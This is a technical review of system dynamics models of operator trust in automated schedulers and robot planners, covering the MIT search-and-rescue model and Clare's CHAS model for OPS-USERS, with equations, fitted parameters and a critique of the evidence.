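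Clare had reasons to concentrate on coverage besides the significant results. Coverage changes continuously, whereas the number of targets found rises in steps and cannot exceed ten. Operators could also see coverage, because the map shaded areas not yet searched, and earlier work had shown that people could improve it. It therefore suits a modeler who needs a quantity that operators perceive and respond to. But the purpose of the search was to find targets, and the standing orders in the standard mission did not mention coverage. The analysis therefore supports a link between frequent intervention and covering more ground, but not success in the mission as a whole.

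The claim that good operators adjust *earlier* has the least support. If the two groups had started out alike and the better operators had then lost trust sooner, the gap in their behavior should have changed over the mission. Clare found no significant change in the gap for either replanning (p = 0.140) or search tasks (p = 0.236), though with only 11 missions in the high group, the test could easily have missed a change. The data fit equally well with operators who intervened more throughout the mission, perhaps because they had never trusted the scheduler much. Ratings taken during the mission could have distinguished operators whose trust fell early from those whose trust was always low, but a single rating at the end cannot.

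## The first two-loop model: robot search and rescue, March 2013

Gao and colleagues presented the MIT group's first system dynamics model of trust in March 2013, three months before Clare, a coauthor, finished the CHAS thesis. It modeled operators who could take manual control, unlike those in OPS-USERS. It is the simplest model in the family and therefore the clearest example of the method. It has one loop for trust and one for overload, and only two of its settings differ between groups of operators.

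### Twenty-four robots in a building

The data came from an experiment on teamwork that Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli reported in *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* (2012). Forty-eight people worked in pairs to find victims in a simulated building. After 15 minutes of training, each pair supervised 24 robots in three 25-minute trials. All three trials used the same building, with its 34 victims in different places each time.

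The robots explored by themselves while the operators watched small pictures from the robots' cameras. An operator who spotted a victim selected that robot, drove it by hand if the victim had gone out of view, and marked the victim's position on the map. Operators could also drive a robot by hand to a part of the building it had missed, but only one robot at a time.

*Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014) describes the robots' path planner, which searched for the route with the highest expected information gain. The planner gave no credit for revisiting a place, but it allowed robots to backtrack, and each robot shared its planned path with only some of the robots nearby. In interviews after the experiment, many participants said they could not trust the planner, because robots kept returning to explored places and left others unexplored.

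Half of the pairs divided the 24 robots, twelve each, and the other half shared them all. The experimenters also varied what happened when an operator spent more than 30 seconds on one robot. In one trial nothing happened, in another an alert suggested switching to a different robot, and in another the system switched robots itself five seconds after the alert. Neither the division of robots nor the alerts significantly changed the number of victims found, but both affected how operators drove the robots by hand. The alerts made people drive more often and for shorter periods. Operators with their own twelve robots drove by hand for an average of 1,167 seconds of each 1,500-second trial, compared with 1,055 seconds for those who shared.

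For the 2013 model, Gao and colleagues reexamined these data and found that the time operators spent driving by hand rose over the three trials (p < 0.001). They then sorted the 144 trials (three for each of 48 people) by how often the operator drove by hand, using five-minute moving averages. Cluster analysis produced six groups, but the researchers dropped three that contained only seven trials in total. The other three became the low, medium and high groups.

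Operators in the low group found significantly fewer victims than the others (p < 0.001). Those in the high group drove far more than those in the medium group but did not find significantly more victims. The more people drove by hand, the more time pressure they reported, although their overall workload ratings did not differ significantly. As in Clare's analysis of OPS-USERS, the tests treated several trials by the same person as if different people had performed them.

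Gao and colleagues concluded that operators lost trust in the planner and therefore drove the robots more, which helped the search until the operators became overloaded. The model expresses this explanation in equations.

### The model, link by link

The search itself is a stock of unfound victims that drains into a stock of found ones. As fewer victims remain, the robots come across them less often. With $U$ for the victims not yet found, $F$ for those found and $N$ for the total, the rate of discovery is

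$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \frac{U}{N}\,(v + h)$$

Clare uses this form in the thesis, where $v$ is the robots' search speed without help and $h$ is the human value added. Clare sets $v$ to 0.011 victims per second and $N$ to 17, which is half of the actual total because the model simulates one member of the pair. If the operator contributes nothing, the simulated robots find 0.66 victims per minute at first, half that once half the victims are found, and 10.6 victims in total by the end of the trial.

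The trust loop starts from this rate of discovery. The simulated operator judges the planner's capability $C$ by comparing the actual rate with an expected rate $E$, so a system that performs exactly as expected has a capability of 100%. Trust $T$ then moves toward this value, at a speed set by the trust time constant $\tau$:

$$C = \frac{dF/dt}{E} \qquad\qquad \frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{C - T}{\tau}$$

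When trust falls, the operator drives the robots by hand more often. This increases the human value added, so the robots find victims faster, the planner appears more capable, and trust recovers. The loop is balancing because only one of its links, the one from trust to driving by hand, reverses the direction of change.

As a side effect of this loop, the simulated operator loses trust partly because victims become scarce. In the March model the expected rate stays fixed throughout the trial, but the actual rate has to fall as victims run out. If the operator contributes nothing, the perceived capability halves by the time half the victims are found, even though the planner works as well as before. A real operator might understand that the last victims are harder to find and not blame the planner. Gao and colleagues list the fixed expectations among the model's limitations, and in the thesis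 Clare lets expectations adjust during the mission.

The overload loop starts from the same hand-driving. The model converts the number of hand-driving actions $n$ directly into a workload $w$ between 0 and 100%. The human value added then depends on both:

$$h \propto \frac{n}{n_0}\,g(w)$$

The constant $n_0$ is a base number of actions, and $g$ is a curve that stays close to 1 until workload reaches about 70% and then drops. Beyond that point, extra driving can slow the search, which lowers trust and leads to still more driving. The diagram in the 2013 paper labels this loop balancing, but past the threshold it is reinforcing, because two of its links reverse the direction of change.

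With Clare's constants, a simulated operator who drives as much as possible without becoming overloaded finds about 13.8 victims, roughly three more than one who never drives. An operator who drives more than that finds fewer, which is how the model reproduces the similar results of the medium and high groups.

The experiment provides only weak evidence that overload was the reason. Nobody recorded the operators' utilization, and the ratings of time pressure show that frequent drivers felt rushed, but not that their driving got worse. An operator driving one robot also cannot fully watch the other cameras, so extra driving could stop helping even without overload.

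### Fitting three groups with two settings

Gao and colleagues first fitted the model roughly to the average of all operators. To simulate the three groups, they changed only the initial trust and the trust time constant, choosing values that brought the curves close to the data. They assumed that people who rarely drove by hand had started with high trust and were slow to change it, and that frequent drivers had started with low trust and were quick to change it.

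| Group | Initial trust | Trust time constant | Victims found, R-squared | Error in final number of victims | Hand-driving, R-squared | Hand-driving, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5,400 s | 0.985 | 0.4% | 0.20 | 33.5 |
| Medium | 60% | 3,600 s | 0.996 | 1.7% | 0.81 | 25.6 |
| High | 15% | 1,800 s | 0.998 | 2.3% | 0.41 | 42.8 |

The excellent fit for victims found provides little evidence about trust, because a model with a suitable search speed and no trust component would produce a similar rising curve. Hand-driving is a better test because trust controls it directly, but the model fit it well only for the medium group, whose hand-driving increased steadily.

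In the high group, the simulated operators drove a lot from the beginning, while the real ones took a few minutes to reach that level. Leaving out the first two minutes lowered the RMSE from 42.8 to 29.5. Gao and colleagues suggest that the mismatch was a temporary effect at the start of the trial.

They defend the low R-squared of 0.20 for the low group by arguing that its hand-driving hardly varied, and that a model which reproduced such small fluctuations would be overfitting. This is a reasonable point about R-squared, but the RMSE is a bigger problem. The error percentages that Clare later reported for the same group imply that its hand-driving averaged only about 100 on the scale used here, so the March model's typical error was about a third of that average, compared with 7% to 8% in the other two groups. The R-squared does not reflect this because it is the square of a correlation,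 which is unaffected if the simulated curve is too high or too low throughout.

The time constants are also longer than the trial, so trust has little time to change. If perceived capability stayed at 50% (an invented figure) for the full 25 minutes, trust would rise from 15% to 35% in the high group, and fall from 60% to 57% in the medium group and from 95% to 84% in the low group. The groups would end in the same order they started. The model does not explain why some people drove more than others, because the modelers supplied most of that difference through the initial trust.

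Gao and colleagues did not claim that these two settings were the only or the best way to represent the groups, and they wrote that fitting a single data set is not enough to validate a model.

### A better fit with a different account of trust

Clare fitted a larger version of the CHAS model to the same three groups for the thesis. It has a delay before operators perceive a change in performance, expectations that adjust over time, and S-shaped curves for several links. An optimizer set the model's values by trying many combinations in search of the smallest error.

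| Group | Initial trust | Trust time constant | Victims found, R-squared | Error in final number of victims | Hand-driving, R-squared | Hand-driving, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 10,000 s | 0.989 | 0.1% | 0.23 | 6.7 |
| Medium | 80% | 466 s | 0.993 | 1.2% | 0.96 | 8.7 |
| High | 80% | 165 s | 0.998 | 0.7% | 0.80 | 16.8 |

The new model fit hand-driving much better. In the low group, the RMSE fell by four-fifths, although R-squared hardly changed. In the high group, the model reproduced the climb during the first few minutes and the slow decline afterwards, but not the smaller fluctuations.

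Some improvement was to be expected, because the new model had many more adjustable settings. The March model had six, two per group. Clare's had fifteen, five per group: initial trust, the trust time constant, the initial expectation, the time over which expectations adjust and the delay in perceiving performance. The optimizer gave all three groups the same initial trust and initial expectation, so only the other three settings differ. The groups also share a dozen constants, such as those that determine the shapes of the curves, and Clare had to estimate many of them from the same experiment.

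Each hand-driving curve consists of 21 five-minute averages, but these overlap, so the curve contains less information than 21 separate measurements would. A 25-minute trial has room for only five such periods without overlap. With five adjustable settings per group, a close match is much weaker evidence than it would be for a long and varied record. The settings also had to fit the curve of victims found, but that curve does little to narrow their possible values.

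The two fits differ most in how they model the operators' trust. In the March model, the groups begin the trial with very different levels of trust, which then change slowly. In Clare's version, all the groups begin at 80%. The high group's trust adjusts within minutes, while the low group's has a time constant of nearly three hours and barely changes. Both versions reproduce the final number of victims to within 2.3%.

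The two settings suggest different design changes. Under the March settings, the operators who drove too little started out trusting the planner too much, so training that gave them a more realistic picture of the planner beforehand could help. Under Clare's settings, they started with the same trust as the best performers but failed to revise it, so a display that made the planner's mistakes easier to notice seems more promising. Asking operators at the start of each trial how much they trusted the planner would have helped decide between these accounts, but the experimenters never measured trust.

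The rise in hand-driving over the three trials is the strongest statistical evidence for a loss of trust, but neither version of the model simulates this change. If operators lost trust from one trial to the next, as Gao and colleagues believed, they should have started the later trials with less of it. Both versions simulate only a single trial, however, and the groups mix first, second and third trials.

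### Other reasons to drive by hand

With no ratings of trust, the models use hand-driving as a proxy for it, but people had other reasons to drive. Most obviously, they often had to drive a robot to mark a victim. The counts do not separate this from driving to explore, so some of the link between hand-driving and victims found may exist because people who spotted more victims had more occasions to drive. Poor observers would then appear in the low group even if they distrusted the planner as much as everyone else.

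Practice could explain part of the increase over the trials. In the 2012 paper, Gao and colleagues reported that trial order significantly affected the number of victims found, which they attributed to learning. Operators had only 15 minutes of training, so they were probably still improving at driving during the first trial. They may have taken over more often in later trials because they had become more confident in their own driving, but this would be represented in the March model as a loss of trust.

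The alerts also make the groups harder to interpret. Operators drove most often, and for the shortest periods, when the system forced them to switch robots. Since Gao and colleagues sorted the trials by how often operators drove, the high group may contain disproportionately many trials with forced switching. Operators in those trials may have driven often because the system kept interrupting them.

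Both models simulate a single operator, who can leave a robot to the planner or leave it unattended, but in half of the pairs a partner could also take it over. Gao and colleagues observed that some of these pairs agreed in advance who would look after which robots. An operator who rarely drove may have been relying on a capable partner, which would appear in the model as trust in the planner. Sharing could also make such an operator look less successful, because a victim marked by one partner was no longer available to the other. Individual results differed more within the pairs that shared robots than within those that divided them (p = 0.036 in the 2012 analysis). Clare's assumption that each person was responsible for 17 victims suits the divided pairs better.

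The interviews remain the best evidence that distrust played a part. Many participants made specific complaints that matched a real weakness of the planner. These complaints support a link between trust and hand-driving, but not any of the numbers the models assign to that link.

The victim totals are weak evidence about trust, because a competing model of the same experiment closely matched them without a trust variable. In *Using Discrete Event Simulation to Model Multi-Robot Multi-Operator Teamwork*, Gao and Cummings treated the operators as servers in a queue. Each time a victim appears on a camera, a task joins the queue and waits until an operator deals with it or it expires. Pairs have one queue if they share the robots and two if they divide them. The model also includes the partners' conversations. Over 1,000 simulated trials for each condition, its results were within one standard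 error of the experimental averages, including those for victims found and marking errors.

Gao and Cummings also used data from the experiment in the queue model, including the time operators needed for each task and the probability that they would drive by hand. Because that probability is an input, the model cannot explain why people drove by hand more as the trials went on. The trust models offer an explanation for changes in hand-driving, but predicting the correct number of victims at the end of a trial is not evidence that the explanation is right.

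## From system performance to trust: the first half of the CHAS model

The CHAS model simulates an entire OPS-USERS mission by tracking how much ground the vehicles have searched, how fast the operator thinks the search is going and should be going, how much the operator trusts the scheduler, and how busy the operator is. It does not represent the map, the individual vehicles or the targets. Three feedback loops connect the quantities it tracks.

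In the trust loop, an operator who notices that the search is slower than expected loses trust in the scheduler and intervenes more often. The interventions help the vehicles cover new ground faster, and trust recovers. In the expectations loop, the operator gradually gets used to the pace of the search, so the standard for judging the scheduler shifts during the mission. In the overload loop, frequent interventions keep the operator so busy that the interventions stop helping. The search then slows, trust falls further and the operator intervenes even more. This loop has little effect until the operator is busy about 70% of the time.

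All three loops share the same causal chain from the rate of coverage to the operator's trust. Trust determines how often the operator creates search tasks and replans, and these interventions in turn affect coverage.

### Covering the map

OPS-USERS divides the map into 4,150 cells of equal area and counts a cell as searched once a vehicle has passed through it. With $U$ for the number of unsearched cells and $N$ for the total, the coverage rate $R$, in new cells per second, is

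$$R = (v + h)\,\frac{U}{N} \qquad\qquad \frac{dU}{dt} = -R$$

As in the robot model, $v$ is the search speed of the vehicles without help and $h$ is the human value added. The fraction $U/N$ slows the search as more of the map is searched, because only about half of the cells a vehicle passes through in a half-searched map are new. The real vehicles estimate where targets could have moved since the last visit and return to the most likely places. Clare does not simulate these estimates and uses the shrinking fraction to represent their effect.

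If the combined speed $s = v + h$ stays constant, the equation has an exact solution. The share of the map covered by time $t$ is

$$A(t) = 1 - e^{-st/N}$$

To find $v$, Clare ran a mission with an "obedient" operator, a comparison that Cummings and colleagues had also used. This operator accepted every schedule the scheduler proposed, changed none of them and created no search tasks, but still identified targets, answered messages and approved weapon launches. With $h$ at zero, a speed of 2.9 cells per second gave the best match. Over the 1,200 seconds of the mission, the solution gives

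$$A = 1 - e^{-2.9 \times 1200/4150} \approx 0.57$$

The vehicles actually covered 56.2% of the map. Over the whole mission, the simulated curve had an R-squared of 0.993 and a typical error of 1.4 percentage points. The speed came from this same run, so the close agreement at the end is not a prediction, but the run does support the shape of the curve. Vehicles that searched 2.9 new cells every second and never returned to an old one would have covered the map at a constant rate and reached 84%.

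In the experiment with adjustable priorities, the average operator covered 61.7% of the map and the high-coverage group covered 76.6%. Clare takes this as evidence that people add value to the automated search. The comparison is reasonable, but it uses only one obedient mission, so it does not show how much coverage varies between such missions.

Clare adds the human contribution to the automated speed because the vehicles can do much of the search alone and a person can also make it worse. An invented $h$ of 1 cell per second throughout the mission raises final coverage from 57% to 68%. An $h$ of 2 raises it only to 76%, because fewer new cells remain. An $h$ of −1 lowers coverage to 42%.

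The obedient run could not test this part of the equation, because $h$ was zero. The fraction $U/N$ multiplies the human contribution as well as the automated one, so the same guidance contributes less and less as the mission goes on. This is questionable because an operator can notice remote areas that the vehicles have neglected, and this skill might matter most when only those areas are left.

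Coverage is also the only measure of mission performance in the final model. An earlier version used the area covered to estimate the number of targets found, and area explained 60% of the variation in that number. Clare removed this estimate because it did not affect anything else in the simulation.

### What the operator sees and expects

The operator does not respond to the coverage rate itself but to a delayed impression of it, the perceived performance $P$. Clare ran the model in a program called Vensim and used its function for third-order smoothing, which passes the rate through three lags in a row. Vensim's *SMOOTH3(input,delay time) 3rd order exponential SMOOTH*, a page of the program's manual, gives equations equivalent to these:

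$$\frac{dL_1}{dt} = \frac{R - L_1}{\tau_P/3} \qquad \frac{dL_2}{dt} = \frac{L_1 - L_2}{\tau_P/3} \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{L_2 - P}{\tau_P/3}$$

$L_1$ and $L_2$ are intermediate steps with no meaning of their own, and $\tau_P$ is the total delay. $L_1$, $L_2$ and the perceived rate all start at the actual rate, so the simulated operator begins with a correct impression. Fitting the model to the average of all sixty missions gave a delay of 150 seconds. If the actual rate suddenly changes and then stays constant, the operator has noticed only 2% of the change after 30 seconds, 19% after 75 seconds and 58% after 150 seconds. With a single lag of the same length, the operator would have noticed 18% after 30 seconds.

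Clare also treats this delay as an indirect measure of how well an operator divides their attention, since someone who struggles to switch between tasks will take longer to notice a slowdown. The best evidence for the delay is that when Clare removed it to simplify the model, the simulated operators no longer reproduced the rises and falls in how often people intervened. But other delays might produce similar swings, and nobody measured how long operators took to notice a change.

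The equations also treat the operator's perception as accurate apart from the delay, a simplification Clare acknowledges. The OPS-USERS map shades the area not yet searched but does not display a coverage rate. An operator has to judge the rate from how quickly the shading disappears, in between identifying targets and reading messages.

The expected performance $E$ is the rate at which the operator thinks the system should be covering new ground. It starts at a value that depends on training and experience, then drifts toward what the operator perceives:

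$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{P - E}{\tau_E}$$

The time constant $\tau_E$ is 190 seconds in the fit to all missions. Clare describes the expectation as a "floating anchor", by analogy with anchoring and adjustment.

This equation comes from research on economic forecasting. Sterman (1986), in *Expectation Formation in Behavioral Simulation Models*, tested a formula called TREND, which uses chained smoothing to represent how people judge a variable's growth rate. One test used US inflation forecasts that a panel of economists had made twice a year since the 1940s. Sterman chose the time constants beforehand, based on known reporting delays and noise in the data. The simulated forecasts missed turning points and understated swings in much the same way as the real ones. They were also too high on average, and moving them one-fifth of the way toward zero inflation reduced the mean error by 29%. With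 fitted time constants, the formula also reproduced old forecasts of energy demand in 1980 and 1985 well.

These results show that people's expectations often follow the recent past with a lag, even among experts with sophisticated tools. Sterman adds that a good match does not prove that forecasters use only the recent past. The economists were forecasting months ahead from published figures, which is quite different from judging a search over a few minutes while doing other work.

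Miczka (2006), in *To TREND or not to*, objects that smoothing and the TREND formula neglect people's reasoning about causes. This matters for OPS-USERS because the search slows as the map is cleared. An operator who can see that most of the map is already clear may lower their expectations before the rate falls, but the simulated operator can do so only after it starts to fall.

### From the gap to trust

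The perceived performance gap $G$ is the shortfall from the expected rate, as a share of that rate:

$$G = \frac{E - P}{E}$$

An operator who expects 3 cells per second and perceives 2.4 has a gap of 20%. A negative gap means the search is going better than expected.

The gap determines the perceived capability of the automation, $C$, through an S-shaped curve:

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,4m(G - G_0)}}$$

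The constant $G_0$ is the gap at which perceived capability is 50%, and $m$ is the steepness of the curve at that point. Clare sets them to 13% and 3, so near the midpoint each additional percentage point of gap lowers perceived capability by about 3 points. Perceived capability is 83% with no gap, 50% with a gap of 13% and about 12% with a gap of 30%. Unlike in the March robot model, a system that performs exactly as expected does not reach 100% perceived capability. It has to exceed expectations by about 12% to reach 95%.

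The curve is S-shaped because that keeps capability between 0 and 100% however large the gap becomes, and because it matches Lee and See's remark that trust appears to decline quite rapidly once reliability drops below a certain level. The numbers in the curve have much weaker support. Clare lists the curve among the relationships estimated from experimental data, but the experiment behind the model measured neither the gap nor perceived capability. Elsewhere in the thesis, Clare describes the curve as notional and calls for more data on it.

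As in the robot model, trust $T$ then moves toward perceived capability with a time constant $\tau$:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{C - T}{\tau}$$

Suppose that trust stands at 80% when the search falls behind and the gap settles at about 16%, which corresponds to a perceived capability of 40%. While the gap stays there, trust follows

$$T(t) = 40 + 40\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Trust is near 55% after one time constant, 45% after two and 42% after three. Clare fitted a time constant of 410 seconds to the average of all missions, so the fall to 55% takes almost seven minutes, about a third of the mission. With a time constant of 60 seconds, it would take one minute.

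The inertia follows earlier trust models, including Gao and Lee's. The equation uses the same time constant whether trust is rising or falling, so an operator in the CHAS model regains trust in the scheduler as quickly as they lose it. Experiments, however, have found that failures lower trust more than successes raise it.

An earlier version of the model represented operators' judgment of the scheduler separately. It based perceived capability on the number of tasks the scheduler left unassigned, because some operators had complained about this. One wrote that the scheduler "would not assign tasks" while some vehicles seemed idle. Clare removed this part after finding that the model matched coverage, utilization, search tasks and replanning equally well without it. The simpler model matched what-if assignments and changes in the scheduler's priorities less well, but Clare dropped both from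 the model because neither differed significantly between the high- and low-coverage missions.

In the simpler version, the coverage rate includes the operator's own contribution, so a modeled operator who improves a poor search with well-placed search tasks sees better performance and trusts the scheduler more. A real operator might credit their own work for the improvement and trust the scheduler less.

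### Low expectations and drifting ones

Trust depends on the gap between the expected and actual coverage rates, so an operator who expects little can trust a poor scheduler. Two operators might watch the same slow search, which covers 2 cells per second. The first expects 2 cells per second, so there is no gap, and rates the scheduler's capability at 83%. The second expects 4, which leaves a gap of 50%, and rates it at about 1%. The second operator's trust will fall and they will start to intervene, while the first will let the search continue.

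Clare simulated an extreme case in which the operator's initial expectation was a tenth of the usual value. For about the first 450 seconds, the search seemed to be doing better than expected, so the operator had little reason to intervene, and the vehicles covered less ground than in the normal simulation.

The idea that people judge automation against their expectations is plausible, and Lee and See also describe trust as an expectancy. But because expectations drift, the operator's standard can fall to match the performance. The following table continues the second operator's example, with perceived performance fixed at 2 cells per second.

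| Time | Expected rate (cells per second) | Gap | Perceived capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4.00 | 50% | 1% |
| 190 s | 2.74 | 27% | 16% |
| 380 s | 2.27 | 12% | 53% |
| 570 s | 2.10 | 5% | 73% |

The search has not improved in those nine and a half minutes. Any steady pace, however slow, eventually leads to the same perceived capability of 83%.

This drift makes the expectations loop reinforcing. Suppose the search slows down. At first the gap widens, trust falls and the operator intervenes more, which speeds the search up again. This trust loop is balancing because three of its links reverse the direction of change: better perceived performance narrows the gap, a larger gap lowers perceived capability, and higher trust reduces interventions. But if the slowdown lasts, the operator comes to expect less. The gap closes, trust recovers, the operator intervenes less and the search slows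 further. The path through expectations has only two reversals, because better perceived performance raises the expectation and so widens the gap.

The same loop can also drive improvement, because an operator who gets used to a fast search expects more, becomes dissatisfied sooner and keeps intervening. The balance between the two loops depends largely on $\tau_E$. If expectations drift quickly, a lasting slowdown triggers only a brief burst of interventions.

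### A search that always slows down

The coverage rate is never steady for long because the map fills up. With an obedient operator, it falls by about 4% per minute, although the scheduler works as well at the end of the mission as at the beginning. The operator's expectation always lags behind the falling rate, so a gap between the two remains.

A result from Sterman's appendix gives the size of this gap. When a quantity grows exponentially, its smoothed value eventually trails it by a constant fraction, which depends on the growth rate and the length of the lag. The same calculation applies to a quantity that shrinks, provided that it shrinks slowly compared with the lag. Once the initial expectation has faded, the gap is therefore

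$$G = \frac{v}{N}\,\tau_E = \frac{2.9}{4150} \times 190 \approx 0.13$$

This is almost exactly the gap at which perceived capability is 50%. A simulated operator who does not intervene will therefore come to rate a perfectly consistent scheduler's capability at about 50%, only because less of the map remains to be searched.

A fixed expectation, as in the March robot model, would lower perceived capability even further. If the obedient operator expected 2.9 cells per second throughout the mission, the gap at the end would be about 52% and perceived capability would be about 1%.

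The formula for the gap is Sterman's formula for the current trend with the sign reversed and without the division by the time horizon. Late in a mission, once the initial expectation has faded, the gap therefore reflects how fast performance is declining rather than how good it is.

An evaluation using the model can therefore predict that operators will come to see a better scheduler as less capable. Suppose a new scheduler searches 4 cells per second without help, so that an obedient operator's mission covers 69% of the map instead of 57%. It also uses up the unsearched cells faster, so the coverage rate declines more steeply. The lasting gap grows to 18%, and perceived capability drops to about 35%. With the starting expectation fitted to all missions, the faster scheduler looks better to the simulated operator for roughly the first ten minutes and worse after that. Real operators might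 well be pleased with the faster coverage.

### What operators reported

Clare later ran an experiment to test the model's predictions. Every two minutes, operators rated perceived performance, their expectations and their trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

Most of the ratings moved in the direction the equations require. Operators' expectations were higher than their perceptions of performance throughout the mission (p = 0.003). Perceived performance declined over time (p < 0.001), and expectations declined more slowly, though this trend was not quite significant (p = 0.072). The gap widened to about 10% by the end (p = 0.011), and trust fell (p < 0.001).

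These results support separate delays for perception and expectation. They are weaker evidence that the gap causes the loss of trust, because any two quantities that change steadily over twenty minutes will appear related. Clare acknowledges this and points to written comments from operators who said they lost trust when the scheduler fell short of their expectations.

The ratings agree less well with the model's starting values. In the fit to all missions of the original experiment, the simulated operator initially expects 9.8 cells per second. The vehicles alone reach 2.9, and the model limits the human contribution to 2, so the highest possible rate is 4.9. The gap is therefore at least 50% at the start of the simulated mission, and the operator sees almost no capability in the scheduler for the first few minutes. The gap then shrinks as the expectation gradually falls, whereas the gap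 in the operators' ratings started small and grew.

The ratings cannot establish what the starting expectation should have been, because the two experiments differed and a seven-point scale does not convert directly into cells per second. But 9.8 seems implausible for people who had completed a tutorial and fifteen minutes of practice on the same system. Nobody had asked the operators what they expected, so no measurement constrained the fitted value. A high starting expectation lowers trust early in the simulated mission, which helps the model reproduce the later rise in interventions, whether or not disappointment caused it.

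## From trust to replanning and workload: the second half of the CHAS model

The second half of the CHAS model converts trust into a rate of search tasks, and that rate into replanning, workload and human value added. These links act instantly, so any lag in the simulated operator's behavior comes from the delays in perception, expectations and trust.

### Search tasks

Simulated operators create more search tasks when they trust the scheduler less. With $T$ for trust and $S$ for the number of search tasks created per two minutes, the relationship is another S-shaped curve:

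$$S = S_{\min} + \frac{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}{1 + e^{\,4m_T(T - T_0)}}$$

The curve lies between a minimum $S_{\min}$ of 1.9 and a maximum $S_{\max}$ of 8 search tasks per two minutes. Its midpoint $T_0$ is at 25% trust, and $m_T = 2$ sets its steepness. A simulated operator with complete trust creates 1.9 search tasks per two minutes, one with 50% trust creates 2.6, one with 25% trust about 5, and one with no trust 7.3. A minimum above zero is plausible because the command center ordered some search tasks regardless of the operator's trust in the scheduler.

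Most of the curve's effect occurs at low trust. A fall from 90% to 60% adds about 0.3 search tasks per two minutes, while a fall from 40% to 10% adds 3.3.

Clare based the curve on the operators' satisfaction ratings, the same stand-in for trust as in the dynamic hypothesis. Clare divided each rating by five to get a trust percentage, so a rating of 1 became 20% and a rating of 4 became 80%. The average search-task rate fell sharply from the lowest ratings to the middle ones and then leveled off, which supports the curve's general shape.

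However, the lowest possible rating counts as 20% trust, so the curve has no data below that point. There it predicts between 5.5 and 7.3 search tasks per two minutes, the rates most likely to overload a simulated operator. The conversion from ratings to percentages is also arbitrary. If a rating of 1 had counted as no trust, the lowest data point would have moved from 20% to 0%, a large shift for a curve with its midpoint at 25%.

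The ratings also show differences between missions, but the simulation applies the curve to a single operator whose trust changes from minute to minute. People who are hard to satisfy may create many search tasks throughout a mission without creating more as their satisfaction falls.

### Replanning without a decision to replan

The model has no rule for when an operator replans. It multiplies the search-task rate by a constant $k$:

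$$\text{replans per two minutes} = kS$$

In the fit to all missions, $k$ is 1.1. Clare justifies the link by noting that the testbed requires a replan before a new search task takes effect. The two rates were also correlated in the experiment (0.567, p < 0.001), but they share only about a third of their variation, so much of the replanning could have other causes. An operator may respond to the flashing green button, a new order or a newly found target, but none of these affects the replan rate in the model. The model therefore can't predict what would happen if the alert required a 10% improvement instead of 5%.

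The model also leaves out what happens after the operator presses the button. The simulated operator spends a fixed time on each schedule and neither accepts nor rejects it. Replanning takes time but brings no benefit, because only search tasks increase the human value added. When Clare set $k$ to almost zero, the operator's workload fell slightly and the search went as well as before, but on the real testbed the vehicles would hardly ever have received the new search tasks. Clare acknowledges this and recommends a more sophisticated model of replanning.

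An earlier version did contain a decision rule. The operator's desire to change the schedule was a stock that grew while the search fell short of expectations. When it crossed a threshold, the operator intervened and the desire dropped to zero. A similar threshold had been crucial to the fit of Gao and Lee's model. Clare removed the rule because nobody could measure such a desire, and because the model matched the rates of search tasks and replanning better without it. People may still have a threshold, however. The main fits used data averaged over many missions, and averaging favors a smooth curve because it blurs the moments at which individuals decide.

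Even after this change, the simulated replan rate had an R-squared of at most 0.04. For another experiment, in which the interface prompted operators to replan at fixed intervals, Clare removed the link to search tasks and entered the replan rate as an input.

### What a search task is worth

To estimate how search tasks affect the search, Clare reduced the model to its coverage equation with a single constant search speed, then adjusted this speed until the simulated coverage matched the recorded coverage of the low group, the high group and all sixty missions. Clare then subtracted the automated speed of 2.9 cells per second to estimate the human value added. The last column gives the value from the model's curve.

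| Missions | Search tasks per two minutes | Fitted speed (cells per second) | Estimated human value added | Value from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low coverage | 2.38 | 2.4 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| All | 2.90 | 3.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| High coverage | 4.42 | 4.9 | +2.0 | +1.9 |

The curve is

$$V(S) = V_{\min} + \frac{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}{1 + e^{-4m_S(S - S_0)}}$$

where $V$ is the effect of search tasks on the search speed before any loss to overload. It ranges from $V_{\min} = -1$ to $V_{\max} = 2$ cells per second, with its midpoint $S_0$ at 2.85 search tasks per two minutes and a steepness $m_S$ of 0.6. An operator who creates fewer than about 2.5 search tasks per two minutes slows the search down. Around the midpoint, one more search task every two minutes adds about 1.6 cells per second, more than half of what the vehicles achieve by themselves.

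This is a very large effect to infer from three points. The curve has four adjustable values, so it could pass through three points whatever the true relationship was. The points also share data, since the sixty missions include the high and low groups. Because Clare had sorted the missions by coverage, the high group was bound to have a faster search than the low group. The estimate attributes the whole difference in speed to search tasks, although the correlation between search-task rate and coverage across missions was only 0.446, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variation.

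The curve is inconsistent with how the model treats the obedient operator, who created no search tasks. The model sets that operator's human value added to zero, but the curve gives −1 cell per second, which would have reduced coverage from 56% to 42%. This contradiction never appears in a simulation because the search-task rate cannot fall below 1.9. Even at that rate, however, a simulated operator who trusts the scheduler completely throughout the mission covers only about 47% of the map.

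A few search tasks should not make the search slower than none would, unless they are badly placed. The low group's slow search may have had another cause. For example, operators who set the scheduler to track or destroy targets may have drawn vehicles away from unexplored areas. The single obedient mission may also have gone unusually well. In either case, the model probably exaggerates how much coverage an operator loses by trusting the scheduler too much.

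The equation also counts search tasks regardless of where they are. In the simulation, a task increases the search speed as soon as the operator creates it, but real vehicles must first receive the new schedule and fly to the area.

### How busy the operator is

Utilization $w$ is the share of time spent on scheduling plus the non-scheduling task load $n$:

$$w = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{S\,a + kS\,b}{120} + n(t)\right\} \qquad\qquad n(t) = 0.30 - 0.0002\,t$$

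Creating a search task takes $a = 2.8$ seconds, and each replan takes $b$ seconds, 6.5 on average. Dividing by 120 converts seconds per two minutes into a share of time. The interface prompts the operator to identify targets, approve weapon launches and use the chat window. These tasks make up the non-scheduling load, which starts at 30% and falls steadily to 6% after 1,200 seconds.

At the average rate of 2.90 search tasks per two minutes, the operator spends 8.1 seconds creating the tasks and 20.7 seconds on the 3.2 replans. Together these take 28.9 of every 120 seconds, or 24%. The operator is therefore busy 54% of the time at the start of the mission and 30% at the end. Each search task takes about ten seconds, including the associated replanning, so one more every two minutes raises utilization by about 8 percentage points.

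With the values Clare used for each group, the equation also shows how the high group could intervene so much more without being busier.

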